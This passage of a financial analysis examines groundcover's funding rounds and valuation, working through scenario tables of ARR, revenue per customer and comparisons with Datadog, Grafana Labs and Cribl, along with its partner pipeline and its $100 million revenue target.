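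CTech's "four times" implies a valuation of about $125 million in April 2025. If both valuations include the money raised, the earlier investors' shares grew to only 3.2 times their April 2025 value, from $125 million to $400 million, before allowing for any new shares issued to employees.

A start-up's valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. Late-stage investors usually get preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back first if the company sells for a low price. groundcover hasn't published its terms, but if they are typical, an employee's ordinary share is worth less than the share price used to calculate the valuation.

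### From seed round to Series C

| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | By September 2022 | $4.5 million | Heavybit (co-lead) | $4.5 million |
| Series A | September 2022 | $20 million | Zeev Ventures | $24.5 million |
| Series B | April 2025 | $35 million | Zeev Ventures | About $60 million |
| Series C | July 2026 | $100 million | One Peak | About $160 million |

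The first two amounts come from a press release by groundcover (2022). Zeev Ventures already owned shares when it led the Series B, but One Peak owned none before the Series C, so the Series C price is slightly better evidence of what an outsider would pay.

The company reported fast growth at each of its last two rounds. In its Series B release, groundcover (2025) reported that ARR had grown over 500% in a year and that it had 60 employees. In July 2026, groundcover reported "over 3x" growth in a year and had 140 employees.

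### What a tripling can mean

Two large contracts could triple a company's ARR from $1 million to $3 million, but going from $15 million to $45 million takes far more customers and a proper sales force. groundcover gave no starting figure for either growth rate, so the table works backwards from three possible levels of ARR in July 2026. It assumes steady threefold annual growth since April 2025 and sixfold growth in the year before that.

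| July 2026 | July 2025 | April 2025 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $6.7 million | $4.8 million | $0.8 million |
| $30 million | $10 million | $7.2 million | $1.2 million |
| $50 million | $16.7 million | $12 million | $2 million |

The 500% growth therefore probably started from one or two million dollars. In the middle row, it added $6 million of ARR, while the later tripling, a smaller percentage increase, added $20 million.

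At this pace, ARR would have grown slightly more than fourfold in the nearly 16 months between the two rounds, about as much as the valuation did. One Peak seems to have paid roughly the same price per dollar of ARR as Zeev Ventures did in 2025. This comparison doesn't depend on the actual ARR, but it assumes that CTech's "four times" is right and that growth was fairly steady.

ARR also differs from revenue, and Globes confused the two when it wrote that groundcover had tripled its "revenue". ARR is the annual value of the subscriptions in force on one day, whereas revenue builds up over the year. If a company's ARR grows at a steady rate from $10 million to $30 million in a year, its revenue for that year is about $18 million. A $500 million valuation would then be 17 times its ARR and 27 times its revenue.

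### Testing the price against 250 customers

CTech says only that groundcover's annual revenue is in the "tens of millions of dollars". It is probably below $80 million, since a company already at that level would hardly describe $100 million as a goal for "the coming years". The next table uses $20 million, $30 million and $50 million as possible levels of ARR. For each, it shows the average revenue per customer, based on 250 customers, and the equivalent number of hosts at the Enterprise list price of $35 per host per month.

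| ARR | Valuation as a multiple of ARR | Average customer pays per year | Hosts per average customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25 | $80,000 | 190 |
| $30 million | About 17 | $120,000 | 286 |
| $50 million | 10 | $200,000 | 476 |

Discounts would raise the number of hosts. So would the cheaper Pro plan, by about a sixth.

The first two rows look the most plausible. Of the customers described earlier, b.well pays less than $120,000 a year, and Nymbus pays around $100,000, since its $200,000 saving was about 67% of its old bill. Either figure may include hosting, which doesn't go to groundcover. Companies also tend to write case studies about their better customers, so many of the other 250 probably pay less.

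Two larger rivals earn less than $200,000 per customer. Datadog's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $140,000 a year per customer, and the totals Grafana Labs (2025) reported work out to about $57,000. Because groundcover advertises savings over Datadog, it would need unusually large customers to earn $200,000 from each.

groundcover reports "multiple seven-figure deals" in the past year. At list price, an Enterprise contract worth $1 million a year would cover about 2,400 hosts. If the company had five such contracts and $30 million of ARR, the other 245 customers would pay an average of $102,000 a year. But the total value of a seven-figure deal may be spread over several years. Globes describes deals worth "millions of dollars each", but the release's wording would also fit deals worth just over $1 million each.

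Losing one of these customers could hurt groundcover, depending on its total ARR. Five contracts of $1 million a year would be a quarter of $20 million in ARR but a tenth of $50 million.

### Who the customers are

groundcover's release says its customers range up to "Fortune 5 enterprises", which would mean some of the five largest American companies by revenue. CTech wrote "Fortune 500" instead. Ynet kept "Fortune 5", so CTech may have corrected what looked like a typing error, or introduced one. In 2025, groundcover had claimed customers in the Fortune 100. It hasn't named the company or companies it means. Even if "Fortune 5" is right, a single department with 50 machines would be enough to justify the phrase, and it would pay $21,000 a year at list price.

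Customer growth is also hard to track. In April 2025, groundcover said "hundreds of enterprises" used its platform. Fifteen months later it had "more than 250 paying customers". The earlier figure probably included users of the free plan. If it counted only paying customers, their number barely grew, and nearly all the ARR growth came from larger contracts.

The July release also mentions "strong net revenue expansion", meaning that existing customers are spending more than before, but gives no percentage. If groundcover's existing customers spent about 20% more each year, as Datadog's do, they would have raised ARR from $10 million to $12 million, and new customers would have had to add the other $18 million. At $120,000 each, that is 150 new customers in a year. This seems achievable for a company that doubled its staff, but it means growth depends heavily on new sales.

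### How the price compares

After its shares fell in November, Datadog was worth 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, which was growing by 35% a year. At $30 million of ARR, groundcover's multiple of 17 is only moderately higher, and its ARR was growing far faster.

Part of that difference disappears when the valuations are compared with gross profit, which is revenue minus direct costs. Datadog's market value is about 16 times its gross profit, and groundcover may keep more of each dollar of revenue than Datadog does because it doesn't pay for hosting.

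Cribl, which sells software for routing and filtering telemetry, raised money at a $3.5 billion valuation after passing $100 million of ARR in October 2023. That is at most 35 times ARR, and probably less, because its ARR had likely grown by the time the deal closed. Investors have therefore paid more for a fast-growing company in this field, but prices from that period are a poor guide to prices in 2026.

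The faster groundcover grows, the sooner its high multiple will stop mattering. It would need $38 million of ARR to bring a $500 million valuation down to Datadog's multiple of 13. Starting from $30 million, it would get there in under three months if it kept tripling each year, or in seven months at 50% annual growth. Starting from $20 million, it would take seven months if it kept tripling, or 19 months at 50% growth. One Peak will have seen the real figures before investing, so the multiple of 25 is a bigger worry for outsiders than it was for One Peak.

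A young company is still riskier than Datadog and its shares are much harder to sell, so investors would normally expect a discount. On these numbers, the price is neither a bargain nor obviously inflated.

### Sales since the round

groundcover's main sales news since July concerns its partners, the resellers and cloud providers that bring it customers. The value of the prospective deals that partners bring in has risen eightfold. The August release dates that rise to "the past year". A blog post by Hui (2026), in *groundcover's Partner Ecosystem Is Scaling Fast*, measures it "since launch".

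groundcover launched the programme in October 2025, so the starting point was probably tiny. If the whole pipeline tripled along with ARR, the partners' share was under 4% before it reached 10%. For every dollar of prospective deals that partners brought in before, they now bring in eight, of which four come from Amazon and Google, which used to bring in none. The other partners therefore quadrupled their contribution, which is still good but less striking than the headline.

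Some of the rise may also reflect a change in how groundcover sells. At the October launch, it planned to sell only through partners in several markets, so customers there who would once have come to groundcover directly may now count as a partner's prospects.

groundcover also said in October that it would judge the programme by the pipeline, customers won, and customers willing to recommend it. The August announcements give a figure only for the pipeline. Until groundcover reports how many of these prospects signed, the programme is a promising sign and little more. Hui says the company will start giving partners money for their own marketing in early 2027, so the results may take some time to show.

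groundcover also bought Wand in September. CTech reported the price as "tens of millions of dollars". If that means at least $20 million, all in cash, the deal used a fifth or more of the Series C. It also raised the headcount above 140, though Riley doesn't say by how much. groundcover doesn't appear to have published new figures for ARR or paying customers since July.

### The target of $100 million

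CTech reports that groundcover aims for annual sales of about $100 million "over the coming years". The time this takes depends on where the company starts and how fast it grows:

| ARR in July 2026 | Tripling each year | Doubling each year | Growing 50% each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 1.5 years | 2.3 years | 4 years |
| $30 million | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 3 years |
| $50 million | 0.6 years | 1 year | 1.7 years |

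The right-hand column is close to what Grafana Labs has achieved at a much larger size. Grafana Labs (2024) reported over $250 million of ARR in August 2024, and its ARR passed $400 million 13 months later, which is growth of a little over 50% a year. Cribl says it reached $100 million of ARR in less than four years. groundcover is five years old, so it won't match that, but the target looks realistic even if growth slows sharply.

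The wording suggests the company expects growth to slow. If it planned to keep tripling, it could have promised $100 million by early 2028 even from the lowest starting point.

To reach $100 million of ARR at an average of $120,000 per customer, groundcover would need about 830 customers, more than three times as many as it has now. That is a modest goal for a company that wants to "replace Datadog", since it is about 2% of Datadog's annualised revenue, but it could still be enough for the investors. At Datadog's present multiple, a company with $100 million of ARR would be worth about $1.3 billion, or 2.6 times groundcover's reported valuation. Investors would earn 38% a year if groundcover reached that value in three years and 27% a year if it took four, before dilution from later rounds.

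groundcover's pricing may make the target harder to reach. Since growth in telemetry doesn't raise its fees, the company has to find new customers, persuade existing ones to monitor more machines, or sell them something else. Wand could work against it here, because software that helps customers run the same services on fewer machines also reduces the number of hosts groundcover can bill for. A separate charge for Wand could make up the difference, but groundcover hasn't announced a price.
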